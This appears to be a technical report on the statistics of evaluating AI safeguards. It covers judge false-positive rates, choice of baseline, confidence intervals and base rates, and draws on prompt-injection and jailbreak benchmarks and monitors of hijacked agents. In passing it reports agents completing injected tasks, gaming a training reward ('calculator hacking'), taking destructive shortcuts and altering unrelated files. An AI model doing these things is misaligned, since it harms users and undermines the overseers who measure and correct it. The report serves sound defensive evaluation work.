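A judge, like a safeguard, has a true-positive rate (TPR), which is the share of harmful cases it labels harmful, and a false-positive rate (FPR), which is the share of harmless cases it labels harmful.

The cases that a judge labels harmful come from two groups. Truly harmful cases make up a share of all cases equal to the true rate, and the judge flags a fraction TPR of them. The rest are harmless, and the judge flags a fraction FPR of those. Adding the two gives the formula that Chouldechova and colleagues use:

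measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Take a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05, and a safeguard that lowers the true rate from 20% to 2%:

| | No safeguard | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 20% | 2% |
| Harmful cases flagged | 0.9 × 20% = 18% | 0.9 × 2% = 1.8% |
| Harmless cases flagged | 0.05 × 80% = 4% | 0.05 × 98% = 4.9% |
| Measured rate | 22% | 6.7% |

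The true relative reduction is 90%, but the measured reduction is (22 − 6.7) ÷ 22, or about 70%. Nearly three-quarters of the measured harm that remains with the safeguard is the judge's false alarms. Even with a perfect safeguard, the measured rate would be 5% and the measured reduction only 77%.

The false alarms distort the relative reduction, and they matter most when real harm is rare. Without them, the measured rates would be 18% and 1.8%, and the reduction would again be 90% despite the missed cases, because the judge misses the same fraction of harmful actions in both conditions.

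A judge can have good overall accuracy and still be poor for this purpose. To check their human labels, Jing and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B label the same 200 cases. It gave 196 usable labels, and 91% of them matched the human ones. But 16 of the 17 mismatches were lawful cases that it labelled forbidden, which gives a TPR of 0.99 and an FPR of 0.17. With those error rates, a true fall from 20% to 2%, a 90% reduction, would be measured as a fall from 33% to 18%, a 45% reduction (own calculations).

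An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

For the measured 6.7%, this gives (6.7 − 5) ÷ 85, or 2%. When the true rate is low, a small error in the estimated false positive rate can greatly change the corrected result. If the evaluator used 6% instead of the correct 5%, the result would be 0.8%, less than half the true value.

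### When the judge errs differently with the safeguard

So far, the judge has had the same error rates with and without the safeguard, and its mistakes have only made the safeguard look less effective than it is. If the error rates differ, the reported results can show a reduction in harm when there was none.

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each produce harmful output half the time. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, but it labels 60% of the first system's output harmful and 46% of the second's. These figures fit a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.3 on the first system, and 0.76 and 0.16 on the second. If the two systems were the same agent without and with a safeguard, the safeguard would appear to reduce harm by 23% even though the actual rate of harm had not changed (own calculations).

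Judges' labelling errors can affect some models more than others. Claude 2.1 had a distinctive way of responding safely that two different judges often labelled harmful, a mistake they rarely made with other models. Another judge flagged responses that contained only an end-of-text marker. AI judges may also favour text written by the model they run on.

A safeguard can cause the same problem by changing what the judge reads. Suppose it makes the agent add a careful justification to every action but doesn't change what the agent does, so the true rate of harmful actions stays at 20%. If the justifications lower the judge's TPR from 0.9 to 0.6 and its FPR from 0.05 to 0.02, the measured rate falls from 22% to 13.6%, and the evaluator would report a 38% reduction.

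Labelling errors can also make a safeguard look less effective than it is. Suppose a safeguard cuts harm from 20% to 2%, but its block notices quote the attack, and the judge mislabels many of these quotations as harmful behaviour. If this raises the judge's false positive rate to 0.2, the measured harm rate with the safeguard is 21.4%, and the measured reduction is about 3% instead of 90%.

Removing the safeguard's messages from the records before the judge reads them would help with the block notices, but not with changes in the agent's own writing. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system tested. For a safeguard, that means having people label a sample of runs with it and a sample without it. But harmful runs become scarce when a safeguard works. If 2% of runs are truly harmful, a random sample of 200 contains about four harmful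 runs, too few to estimate the judge's true positive rate (TPR) usefully.

It is often more practical for people to check every case the judge flags. In the first example, with 1,000 runs on each side, that would be 220 cases without the safeguard and 67 with it. This removes the false alarms if the reviewers are right, and it restores the 90% if the judge also misses the same share of harmful cases on both sides. To test whether it does, the reviewers would also have to read some of the runs the judge labelled harmless.

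## Turning two rates into a reduction

Once the cases are labeled, the evaluator has one harm rate without the safeguard and one with it. Calculating the reduction by subtracting and dividing these rates is easy, but "without the safeguard" can describe several different agents, and both rates are estimates from a limited number of cases.

### Choosing the baseline

An evaluator can compare the protected agent with a bare agent, an agent with its default protections, or an older model. Comparing it with the bare agent shows what all the protections do together. Comparing it with the agent with default protections shows what a new safeguard adds, which is what a customer deciding whether to switch it on needs to know. Comparing it with the older model shows how much users gain from upgrading, but much of that gain may come from the new model and not from the safeguard.

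In August 2025, Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* introduced a browser extension that lets Claude click and type on websites. In 123 test cases from 29 attack scenarios, prompt injections succeeded 23.6% of the time before Anthropic added its new mitigations and 11.2% afterwards, a fall of 12.4 percentage points, or 53% (own calculations). Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, argued that 11.2% was still "a catastrophic failure rate". His objection is about the attacks that still work, so a larger relative reduction wouldn't answer it.

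It isn't clear which baseline Anthropic used. The text gives 23.6% as the rate without safety mitigations, but the chart's caption describes the same product as having "only previous safety mitigations". If the caption is right, the 53% is the reduction from adding the new mitigations to the old ones. The 11.2% also doesn't match a whole number of successes out of 123, since 13 would be 10.6% and 14 would be 11.4%. Anthropic may have averaged several runs of each case.

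In November 2025, Anthropic published clearer figures for four models, each tested alone, with the extension's original safeguards and with improved ones. An automated attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. With the improved safeguards, attacks on the newest model, Opus 4.5, succeeded 1.4% of the time. The reduction depends on what that is compared with (own calculations):

| Baseline | Baseline rate | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
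|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 alone | 8.0% | 6.6 points | 83% |
| Opus 4.5, original safeguards | 7.6% | 6.2 points | 82% |
| Sonnet 4 alone | 13.8% | 12.4 points | 90% |
| Sonnet 4, original safeguards | 10.7% | 9.3 points | 87% |

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* (2026) reports that no attack on the original test succeeded against the newest models, even without the additional safeguards. The company therefore replaced it with a test that uses stronger attacks from professional red-teamers. On the new test, attacks against Opus 4.5 succeeded 17.6% of the time with no safeguards and 16.7% of the time with the strongest safeguards from November 2025. That is a 5% reduction (own calculation), compared with 83% on the original test for the same model with what appear to be the same safeguards. Anthropic had also changed the grader and turned on the model's extended thinking,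 but the stronger attacks are the most likely explanation for the drop.

The new test also shows why an older model is a risky baseline. Going from Opus 4.5 with its old safeguards to Opus 5 with the current ones cut the attack success rate from 16.7% to zero, a 100% reduction. But changing the model alone, with no safeguards on either, cut the rate from 17.6% to 3.8%, which left at most 3.8 points for the new safeguards to remove.

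### Keeping everything else the same

To credit a safeguard with a reduction, an evaluator has to run the same cases on the same model with and without the safeguard. Both sets of runs should also have the same limits on steps, text and attempts, and be labeled by the same judge.

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) used a paired design of this kind in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. They measured how much jailbreaks increase unsafe responses from eight chat models, so their result is not a harm-reduction rate for agents. They sent each model 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then rewritten as jailbreaks, with the same settings and the same automated judge. Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Because the underlying requests were identical, the 7.57-point difference can't come from one set containing more harmful requests. A safeguard evaluator can copy the design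 by running the same attacks with and without the safeguard and changing nothing else.

Some of the 7.57 points may be judge error. On a sample of human-labelled responses, the MLCommons judge flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. At that error rate, a perfectly safe model would have 37.9% of its responses flagged, yet the benchmark's overall rates are 11% and 19%. So the labelled sample must have been much harder to judge than the full benchmark, probably because it contained only responses to jailbreaks, which are harder to label than responses to plain requests. Three of the eight models seemed safer under attack, and Maple and colleagues can't tell whether those models resisted the jailbreaks, failed to understand them, or gave responses that the judge mislabelled.

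A simple check is to run the unprotected agent twice and calculate the "reduction" between the two runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar null test, which compares two samples from the same model. Jin and colleagues' three identical reruns had 25, 25 and 29 successful attacks, which would give a reduction of up to 14% with no safeguard (own calculation).

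### ToolSafe's 65%

In *ToolSafe*, Mou and colleagues combined their TS-Guard classifier with TS-Flow. When TS-Guard flags a tool call, TS-Flow passes the classifier's analysis back to the agent, which can then revise its plan and continue. They tested agents running GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-14B on AgentDojo and on two versions of Agent Security Bench. In the direct version, the attacker's instruction is attached to the user's request.

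| Model and test | No safeguard | With safeguard | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 56.16% | 1.16% | 55.0 points | 98% |
| GPT-4o, Agent Security Bench, direct | 82.25% | 6.76% | 75.5 points | 92% |
| GPT-4o, Agent Security Bench, indirect | 80.00% | 6.19% | 73.8 points | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AgentDojo | 17.59% | 1.79% | 15.8 points | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Agent Security Bench, direct | 95.25% | 7.25% | 88.0 points | 92% |
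| Qwen2.5-14B, Agent Security Bench, indirect | 86.50% | 7.00% | 79.5 points | 92% |
| Mean | 69.6% | 5.0% | 64.6 points | 93% |

(The reductions and means are this report's own calculations.) Mou and colleagues don't show how they calculated the 65% reported in their abstract, but it matches the mean absolute reduction, and none of the relative reductions is below about 90%. The 65% is almost certainly in percentage points, though this is an inference from the table. Someone who read it as a relative reduction would think that about a third of the successful attacks still get through, when the true share is about 7%. The rates measure how often the agent completed the attacker's task, not how often it made harmful tool calls.

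The paper's other results make it possible to calculate the reduction from four baselines, each averaged over the same six tests (own calculations):

| Compared with | Mean attack success rate | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 69.6% | 64.6 points | 93% |
| Sandwich defence | 63.6% | 58.6 points | 92% |
| LlamaFirewall using GPT-4o-mini | 17.6% | 12.5 points | 71% |
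| LlamaFirewall using TS-Guard | 4.2% | −0.8 points | −19% |

LlamaFirewall is an existing safeguard that ends the run when it detects an attack. The last row compares two ways of using the same classifier. In all six tests, sending feedback to the agent stopped slightly fewer attacks than ending the run. So the protection comes from the classifier, and the feedback helps the agent complete more of the user's work.

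The two sides of the main comparison also differed in how much text the agent read. On AgentDojo, the safeguard's feedback gave the GPT-4o agent 36% more to read and the Qwen agent 89% more. In principle, any interruption might make an agent reconsider. An evaluator could test this by sending neutral messages of similar length at the same points. In a related experiment with Qwen2.5-14B on the indirect Agent Security Bench test, Mou and colleagues returned only the classifier's safety rating, without its analysis. The attack success rate fell from 86.5% to 26.0%, compared with 7.0% with the full feedback, so most of the reduction came with the rating alone.

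All four undefended rates on Agent Security Bench are multiples of 0.25%, which suggests 400 cases covering all ten of the benchmark's scenarios. If so, the test included the three scenarios that supplied TS-Guard's training data. Two of the protected rates, 6.76% and 6.19%, are impossible with 400 cases, so some protected runs may be missing (own inferences).

### RAIL Guard's 33%

*RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) tested a safeguard that evaluates each tool call and, if it blocks one, can ask the agent to revise its plan. The share of runs without an unsafe tool call rose from 89.4% to 92.9%, a gain of 3.5 points, or 4% in relative terms. The unsafe share fell from 10.6% to 7.1%, a relative reduction of 33%, which is the figure in the abstract. ToolSafe's 65% is a reduction in percentage points, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The reductions for ToolSafe and RAIL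 Guard are 65 and 3.5 points, or 93% and 33% in relative terms. The two papers used different tests and models, so even the matched figures don't rank the safeguards.

RAIL Guard's average also covers very different results for the four models it tested (reductions are own calculations):

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 8.0% | 16.8% | 8.0% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
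| Check of the agent's text only | 7.2% | 14.0% | 2.4% | 8.8% | 8.1% |
| Full safeguard | 4.4% | 14.0% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 7.1% |
| Relative reduction, full safeguard | 45% | 17% | 25% | 58% | 33% |

The middle condition checks what the agent writes and stops its tool calls if the text looks unsafe. A company that already had this simple check would get only a 12% average reduction from switching to the full safeguard, and for Claude the unsafe rate would rise from 2.4% to 6.0%. Verma and colleagues explain that when Claude refuses in text, it also tends not to make the tool call.

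The paper states that each condition had 1,600 runs, from 400 scenarios on four models. But every single-model rate in the table is a multiple of 0.4%, which suggests 250 scenarios per model and 1,000 runs per condition. The reported p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the safeguard did nothing) is 0.007, which also fits 1,000 runs. With 1,600 it would be about 0.0005 (own calculations). The result looks real either way, but it is based on only about 106 unsafe runs without the safeguard and 71 with it.

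### Averaging several reductions

The 33% comes from averaging the rates first and then calculating one reduction, which is a ratio of means. Calculating a reduction for each model and averaging those gives a mean of ratios, here 36%. The two methods can disagree badly when one test has hardly any harm to begin with, as in this invented example:

| Test | No safeguard | With safeguard | Relative reduction |
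|---|---|---|---|
| Common harm | 50 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 80% |
| Rare harm | 1 of 100 | 2 of 100 | −100% |
| Mean of ratios | | | −10% |
| Ratio of means | 51 of 200 | 12 of 200 | 76% |

One extra harmful run in the second test is enough to make the mean of ratios negative. The ratio of means barely changes, because it weights each test in proportion to its baseline harm. That makes it the better summary of how much harm the safeguard prevented overall. But it can hide a safeguard's complete failure on a rare and serious harm, so readers still need the result for each test.

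The MLCommons results have the same problem in real data. Jailbreaks multiplied the unsafe-response rate by 2.8 on average across the eleven types of harm, but multiplied the overall rate by only 1.7. Violent crimes account for much of the gap. Their rate rose almost elevenfold, from 1.56% to 16.67%, but 1.56% is only three of 192 responses (24 requests to each of eight models). With two unsafe responses at baseline, the multiplier would have been 16, and with four, 8 (own calculations).

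For ToolSafe, both methods give a relative reduction of 93%, because the safeguard removed a similar share of the harm in every test. The absolute reduction depends more on how the tests are weighted. AgentDojo's rates are consistent with its 949-case version, which has more than twice as many cases as each Agent Security Bench test. Weighting every case equally, instead of every test, would lower the mean absolute reduction from 65 percentage points to about 55 (own calculation).

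### How uncertain the reduction is

In the invented email example, 20 of 100 runs contained a harmful action without the safeguard and 8 of 100 did with it. A confidence interval gives a range for each true rate, and a 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. Metere (2026), in *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes*, uses the Wilson interval, which works reasonably well even for rates near zero. For k harmful runs out of n, with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval:

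centre = (k + z²/2) ÷ (n + z²)

distance to each end = z ÷ (n + z²) × √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)

This gives 13% to 29% without the safeguard and 4% to 15% with it. The more familiar interval, the rate plus or minus about two standard errors, shrinks to a single point when k is zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. (CLT stands for the central limit theorem, which justifies them in large samples.)

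The reduction needs an interval of its own. A common approximation for separate groups of runs uses the ratio of the two rates, here 8% ÷ 20% = 0.4. If a of n runs are harmful without the safeguard and b of m with it, the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is:

√(1/a − 1/n + 1/b − 1/m) = √(1/20 − 1/100 + 1/8 − 1/100) = 0.39

Dividing and multiplying 0.4 by e^(1.96 × 0.39) gives a range from 0.18 to 0.87, so the "60% reduction" could be anything from 13% to 82%. Anthropic's first browser result is similarly uncertain. If its 123 cases were single, independent runs with 29 successful attacks before and 14 after, the interval for the reduction would be about 13% to 73% (own calculations). NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* lists poorly quantified uncertainty as a common weakness in AI benchmark analysis.

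### When nothing harmful happened

If none of 100 protected runs is harmful, the calculated reduction is 100%, but the true rate may not be zero. To find out how high it could plausibly be, take the probability that n runs are all harmless, (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance of harm in each run. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a test finds harm in 0 of 100 runs with the safeguard, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. With a baseline rate of 20%, the reduction is probably at least 85%, but with a baseline of 3%, the safeguard could have had no effect.

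In its August 2025 announcement, Anthropic also reported that its mitigations cut the success rate of four browser-specific attack types from 35.7% to 0%. It didn't give the number of cases, but 35.7% matches 5 out of 14 or 10 out of 28. If there were only 14 cases, the true rate after the mitigations could still be as high as 19%. On a later help page, Anthropic reports a success rate of less than 0.08% against Opus 4.8 in internal tests. If no attacks succeeded, it would need about 3,750 attempts to support that upper limit (own calculations).

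Clean results are even less useful for showing that a small risk has become smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers using a 520-prompt test to tell whether the harm rate is 0.1% or 0.05%. The test would come out clean 59% of the time at the higher rate and 77% of the time at the lower one, so a clean result barely distinguishes them. Shifting the odds tenfold towards the lower rate would take about 4,600 prompts, all with clean results (own calculations), compared with only 458 if the two rates were 1% and 0.5%.

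Clean tests can be strong evidence when harm is fairly common, and Kaur doesn't conclude that they are worthless. If the harm rate is 1%, 520 prompts should produce about five harmful responses, and if it is 0.5%, two or three. Finding none is therefore strong evidence for the lower rate, and finding only one also favours the lower rate. These calculations assume that the prompts are roughly independent.

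### Comparing the same cases

The interval for the email example treated the two sets of 100 runs as unrelated. If the evaluator ran the same cases with and without the safeguard, it's better to match them up. Cases that turned out the same both times say nothing about which version is safer, so McNemar's test uses only the disagreements. Let b be the number of cases that were harmful only without the safeguard, and c the number that were harmful only with it:

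test statistic = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

A value above 3.84 corresponds to a p-value below 5%. The same fall from 20 harmful cases to 8 can arise in different ways:

| | Harmful both times | Only without the safeguard (b) | Only with the safeguard (c) | Test statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard only helps | 8 | 12 | 0 | 10.1 | 0.001 |
| Mixed results | 2 | 18 | 6 | 5.0 | 0.02 |

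The evidence is stronger in the first row, even though the two rates are the same in both rows. In the second row, the evaluator should read the six cases that were harmful only with the safeguard. The safeguard may have provoked the harm, for example by blocking a safe route to the goal, or the agent may just have acted differently the second time.

Repeating each case helps separate these explanations. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that random variation in a model's answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, averaging over repeated answers reduced the standard error of a paired comparison from 4 percentage points to 1 or 2.

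### Counting scenarios instead of repeats

The 100 runs in the email example came from 25 scenarios, with four runs each. If none had been harmful and all the runs were independent, the 3 ÷ n rule would give an upper limit of 3%. But if all four runs of a scenario always ended the same way, the evaluator would effectively have only 25 observations, and the limit would be about 12%. The appropriate limit is somewhere between 3% and 12%.

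In RAIL Guard's healthcare results, for example, the unsafe rate with the full safeguard was 0.0%. The paper's rates for each domain suggest 50 scenarios run on four models, or 200 runs. The upper limit on the true unsafe rate is 1.5% if all the runs are independent and 6% if the four models always succeed or fail together (own calculations).

For results above zero, an evaluator can calculate the interval by resampling whole scenarios, a method available in the software library *evalci* (2026). The program draws 25 scenarios at random from the original 25, allowing repeats, and keeps all the runs for each one, with and without the safeguard. It recalculates the reduction for each of a few thousand such draws, and the middle 95% of those reductions form the interval. This doesn't work for a clean result, because every draw would also be clean.

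Ignoring this grouping makes results look more precise than they are. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. Even methods that account for the grouping can be unreliable when there are few scenarios. *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulations with 40 independent tasks, one standard type of 95% interval contained the true values only about 91% to 94% of the time.

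Their experiments with real agents also show that reporting the best of several versions can overstate its advantage. They compared a basic agent with two enhanced ones on 40 customer-service tasks, running each task twice. The better enhanced version beat the basic agent by 3.75 percentage points, or three runs out of 80 (own calculation). On 40 new tasks, the two scored the same. A developer who tunes a safeguard or picks the best of several should therefore measure the reduction again on scenarios that weren't used for tuning or selection. Xu and colleagues point out that repeating the old tasks more times can't replace testing on new ones.

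## Carrying the result from the test set to real use

Evaluators fill test sets with harmful cases because they need many of them to get reliable measurements. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of programs that look for hijacked or misbehaving agents. In the test sets that mixed harmful and harmless cases, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the cases. The share is probably far smaller in ordinary use, and some figures measured on a test set change a lot when harm is rare.

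### Which measures survive the change

Changing the proportions of harmful and harmless cases affects neither the miss rate nor the false-positive rate, but precision falls as harm becomes rarer.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured this fall with financial data. Their detector inferred economic announcements from sudden price moves, and they checked its output against official calendars. They ran it on three sets of dates:

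| Share of dates with a real announcement | Precision |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 82% | 91% |
| 10.5% | 18% |

Averaging the first two results would have given an expected precision of 95.5% on the third set. The detector accepted about 36% of dates with no announcement, which is a very high rate, but the first set had no such dates. A test set with few harmless cases therefore gives almost no information about false alarms. The miss rate also rose, from 10% on the first set to about a third on the other two (own calculations).

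The miss rate and false-positive rate carry over to real use only if the kinds of case are the same as in the test. One detector in Abbasi and colleagues' study flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions, but 39% of those the benchmark classed as hard. With attacks in 2% of sessions, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard. A test with many hard harmless cases can therefore make a safeguard look worse than it would be in practice.

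New tools can have the opposite effect. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools in this detector's training data, its false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66%. On a different benchmark, AgentDojo, it flagged 22.4% of harmless runs and 22.5% of hijacked ones, which is no better than chance. AlignmentCheck, a monitor that uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's goal, was not trained on either benchmark and distinguished harmless runs from hijacked ones much better. But at a 2% attack rate, only about one in ten of its alerts would be correct.

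The relative reduction can also change because the mix of harms in real use differs from the mix in the test. The safeguard in the invented email example stopped 93% of harmful actions that followed planted instructions and 60% of the others. If planted instructions caused 10% of the harm in real use, instead of 60% as in the test, the overall reduction would fall from 80% to 63% (0.1 × 93% + 0.9 × 60%).

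### Precision at a chosen base rate

An evaluator who trusts the miss rate and false-positive rate can calculate precision for any base rate, written here as π. Out of all actions, a share π is harmful, and the safeguard blocks a fraction (1 − miss rate) of those. The remaining share, 1 − π, is harmless, and the safeguard blocks a fraction of those equal to the false-positive rate. Precision is the first group of blocks divided by all blocks:

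precision at π = π × (1 − miss rate) ÷ [π × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − π) × false-positive rate]

The email safeguard, with a miss rate of 20% and a false-positive rate of 2%, had a precision of 68% when 5% of actions were harmful. Its precision falls to 29% when 1% of actions are harmful, and to 4% when 0.1% are.

Half the records in the *PreAct-Bench* test set are unethical. To estimate how monitors would do outside that test set, *PreAct-Bench* uses this formula with an assumed base rate of 8%. It calls a monitor informative if the monitor misses at most 25% of unethical records and at least 70% of its alerts are correct. None of the monitors in the paper's main comparison met both conditions.

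| Monitor | Miss rate | Precision at 8% | Precision at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 14% | 35% | 6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 27% | 89% | 49% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 62% | 90% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31% | 100% | unclear |

The last column is our calculation from the published averages, so it is approximate. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms, but the benchmark has only 500 ethical records. By the 3 ÷ n rule, its false-positive rate could be as high as 0.6%, and its precision at a 1% base rate could then be as low as 54%.

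The 8% is also a generous assumption. It is the share of malicious requests among real queries to chatbots, and *PreAct-Bench* acknowledges that this isn't how often models misbehave. If agents misbehave less often than users do, the 1% column may be more realistic.

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) works through an example with 100,000 video calls, voice calls or messages, some from impostors. A hypothetical defence stops 90% of the attacks and lets 99% of the harmless interactions through.

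| Base rate | Attacks | Prevented | Harmless interactions interrupted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

If 0.1% of interactions are attacks, the defence interrupts about eleven harmless interactions for every attack it stops. Catching every attack would raise precision, the share of interruptions that stop attacks, only from 8.3% to 9.1% (own calculation). Letting 99.9% of harmless interactions through instead would raise it to 47.4%. When harm is rare, a developer who wants trustworthy alerts should therefore work mainly on reducing false positives.

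Since nobody knows the base rate exactly, Ho and colleagues recommend giving precision for a plausible range of rates.

### Harms prevented per 100,000 actions

Precision describes the alerts. A company deciding whether to use a safeguard will also want to know how much harm it would prevent:

harms prevented per 100,000 actions = 100,000 × baseline rate × relative reduction

For the email safeguard, with its 80% reduction and 2% false-positive rate, the results are:

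| Baseline rate | Harms prevented | Harmless actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked per harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,000 | 1,900 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 800 | 1,980 | 2.5 |
| 0.1% | 80 | 1,998 | 25 |
| 0.01% | 8 | 2,000 | 250 |

The headline figure would be 80% in every row, even though the benefit shrinks. The number of blocked harmless actions also barely changes, because nearly all actions are harmless at all four rates.

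The baseline should include only harm that would have happened without the defence. An employee may refuse an impostor's request unaided, so Ho and colleagues recommend a control group with no defence. Suppose 30 of the 90 attacks counted as prevented at a 0.1% base rate would have failed anyway. The defence then prevented 60 harms, and it interrupted 17 harmless interactions for each harm prevented, rather than 11 (own calculations).

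### Estimating the base rate

The most direct method is to draw a random sample of real traffic and label it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the model would misbehave after release.

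For misbehaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, these samples correctly predicted a rise or fall 84% of the time. For disallowed content, such as sexual material, the researchers could also compare the samples with prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. The samples were right 92% of the time and the chosen prompts 54%, which is close to chance. This is good evidence for random sampling, but some forecasts of the actual rate were far off. The researchers predicted that "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward, would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, and the measured rate after release was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

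A random sample also represents only the traffic it comes from. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from OpenAI's coding agent and API. Much of the work people give to agents falls into those categories.

When harm is very rare, a sample can easily miss it, and labelling errors can outnumber the real cases. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 actions has a 37% chance of containing no harmful ones. A judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless replies would report about 100 false cases per 100,000 replies, nearly three times the measured rate of calculator hacking (own calculations).

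Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls at random from the company's API and classed 0.8% of them as apparently irreversible. That 0.8% includes ordinary actions such as emailing a customer, so it isn't a rate of harm. Claude assigned the labels, and privacy rules prevented people from checking the underlying data. Anthropic believes that many of the apparent data thefts in the sample were safety tests, so even real traffic can contain artificial harm.

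Incident logs are better at showing what kinds of harm occur than how often they occur. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) collected 547 confirmed safety failures of coding agents from public issue trackers on GitHub, a site where developers share code. It found that the most consequential failures happened during ordinary tasks rather than through deliberate misuse. But calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many tasks the agents performed. People also report only the failures they notice, and a user may never notice a successful data theft.

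Counting flagged sessions can overestimate or underestimate the base rate. In the 0.1% row above, the email safeguard would block 2,078 actions per 100,000. Treating every block as a prevented harm would give a base rate of 2.1%, about 20 times the true value.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 20,574 real coding sessions for places where a developer objected to what the agent had done. The model found 29,896 such places, but only 16,118 remained after a second pass checked the evidence. The method misses every failure that a developer fixed without comment or never noticed.

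Reviewers can remove the false alarms by checking every flagged action. To find out what the safeguard missed, they also need to check a large random sample of the unflagged actions. In the same row, 20 of the 97,922 actions that the safeguard allowed are harmful, so a sample of 5,000 would contain about one harmful action.

A test set full of attacks is the practical way to measure the miss rate, while ordinary traffic is better for measuring the false-positive rate and the base rate. Anyone making an estimate for real use therefore has to combine figures from different sources, and should state where each one came from.

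### When agents rarely misbehave in the first place

A low baseline also makes a reduction hard to measure. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested whether a one-page file of rules keeps coding agents within set boundaries. Three agents faced temptations such as a destructive shortcut, a planted instruction and a recommendation to install an invented software package. In the comparison runs, which used a neutral file and no safeguard that could block the agents, they crossed a boundary in only 4 of 60 runs (6.7%).

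Even a perfect safeguard could lower that rate by only 6.7 percentage points. If it were tested on the same 60 cases and stopped all four crossings without causing any new ones, McNemar's test would give (4 − 1)² ÷ 4 = 2.25, below the 3.84 needed for a p-value under 5%. An 80% chance of detecting a safeguard that halved the rate would require about 670 separate runs with the safeguard and another 670 without it (own calculations).

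Dhuri also put a gate in front of the test service to block and log forbidden requests. Agents tried to cross a boundary in 3 of 45 runs with no rules file and 2 of 45 with one. The difference is a single run, though a careless summary could call it a 33% reduction. Dhuri sensibly draws no conclusion from it. A scripting error also left the gate switched on, so for most of these boundaries the study can't show how often agents would have succeeded without it.

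The baseline also depends on what counts as a crossing. Three of the four boundaries involved requests to the test service. If every forbidden request that reached the service counts, including those it refused, then 7 of 45 runs (16%) had a crossing. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which defines violations much more broadly, found that coding agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management tasks and altered their software environment improperly in up to 53% of system tasks. A broad definition gives a safeguard more violations to prevent, but many of those it prevents may be minor annoyances.

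### Rare but severe harms

A safeguard that prevents eight harms per 100,000 actions may still be worth having if each of those harms would have deleted a company's database. Anthropic makes a similar point about its traffic sample, where high-risk actions were rare but a single error could have serious consequences.

Blocking does more good than harm on average if the harms it prevents are worse in total than the wrongly blocked actions. At a 0.1% baseline, the email safeguard blocks 25 harmless actions for each harm it prevents, so the average harm has to be more than 25 times as bad as a wrongly blocked action. At 0.01%, it has to be more than 250 times as bad. Many harms would easily be that bad if a false alarm takes only a few seconds of the user's time.

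*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) applies the same logic to monitors that interrupt a model's reasoning when they detect a possible mistake. Interrupting sound reasoning sometimes introduced errors. For the small model Llama-3.1-8B, at least 56% to 59% of the alerts had to be right for the interruptions to improve accuracy overall.

A company can block fewer harmless actions per harm prevented by checking only high-stakes actions, as Ho and colleagues suggest. Suppose 100,000 actions include 100 harmful ones, and 60 of those are among 2,000 payments and deletions. If the email safeguard reviewed only those 2,000 actions, and its error rates stayed the same, it would prevent 48 harms and block 39 harmless actions. That is less than one harmless action blocked per harm prevented, instead of 25. But the safeguard would not check the other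 40 harmful actions.

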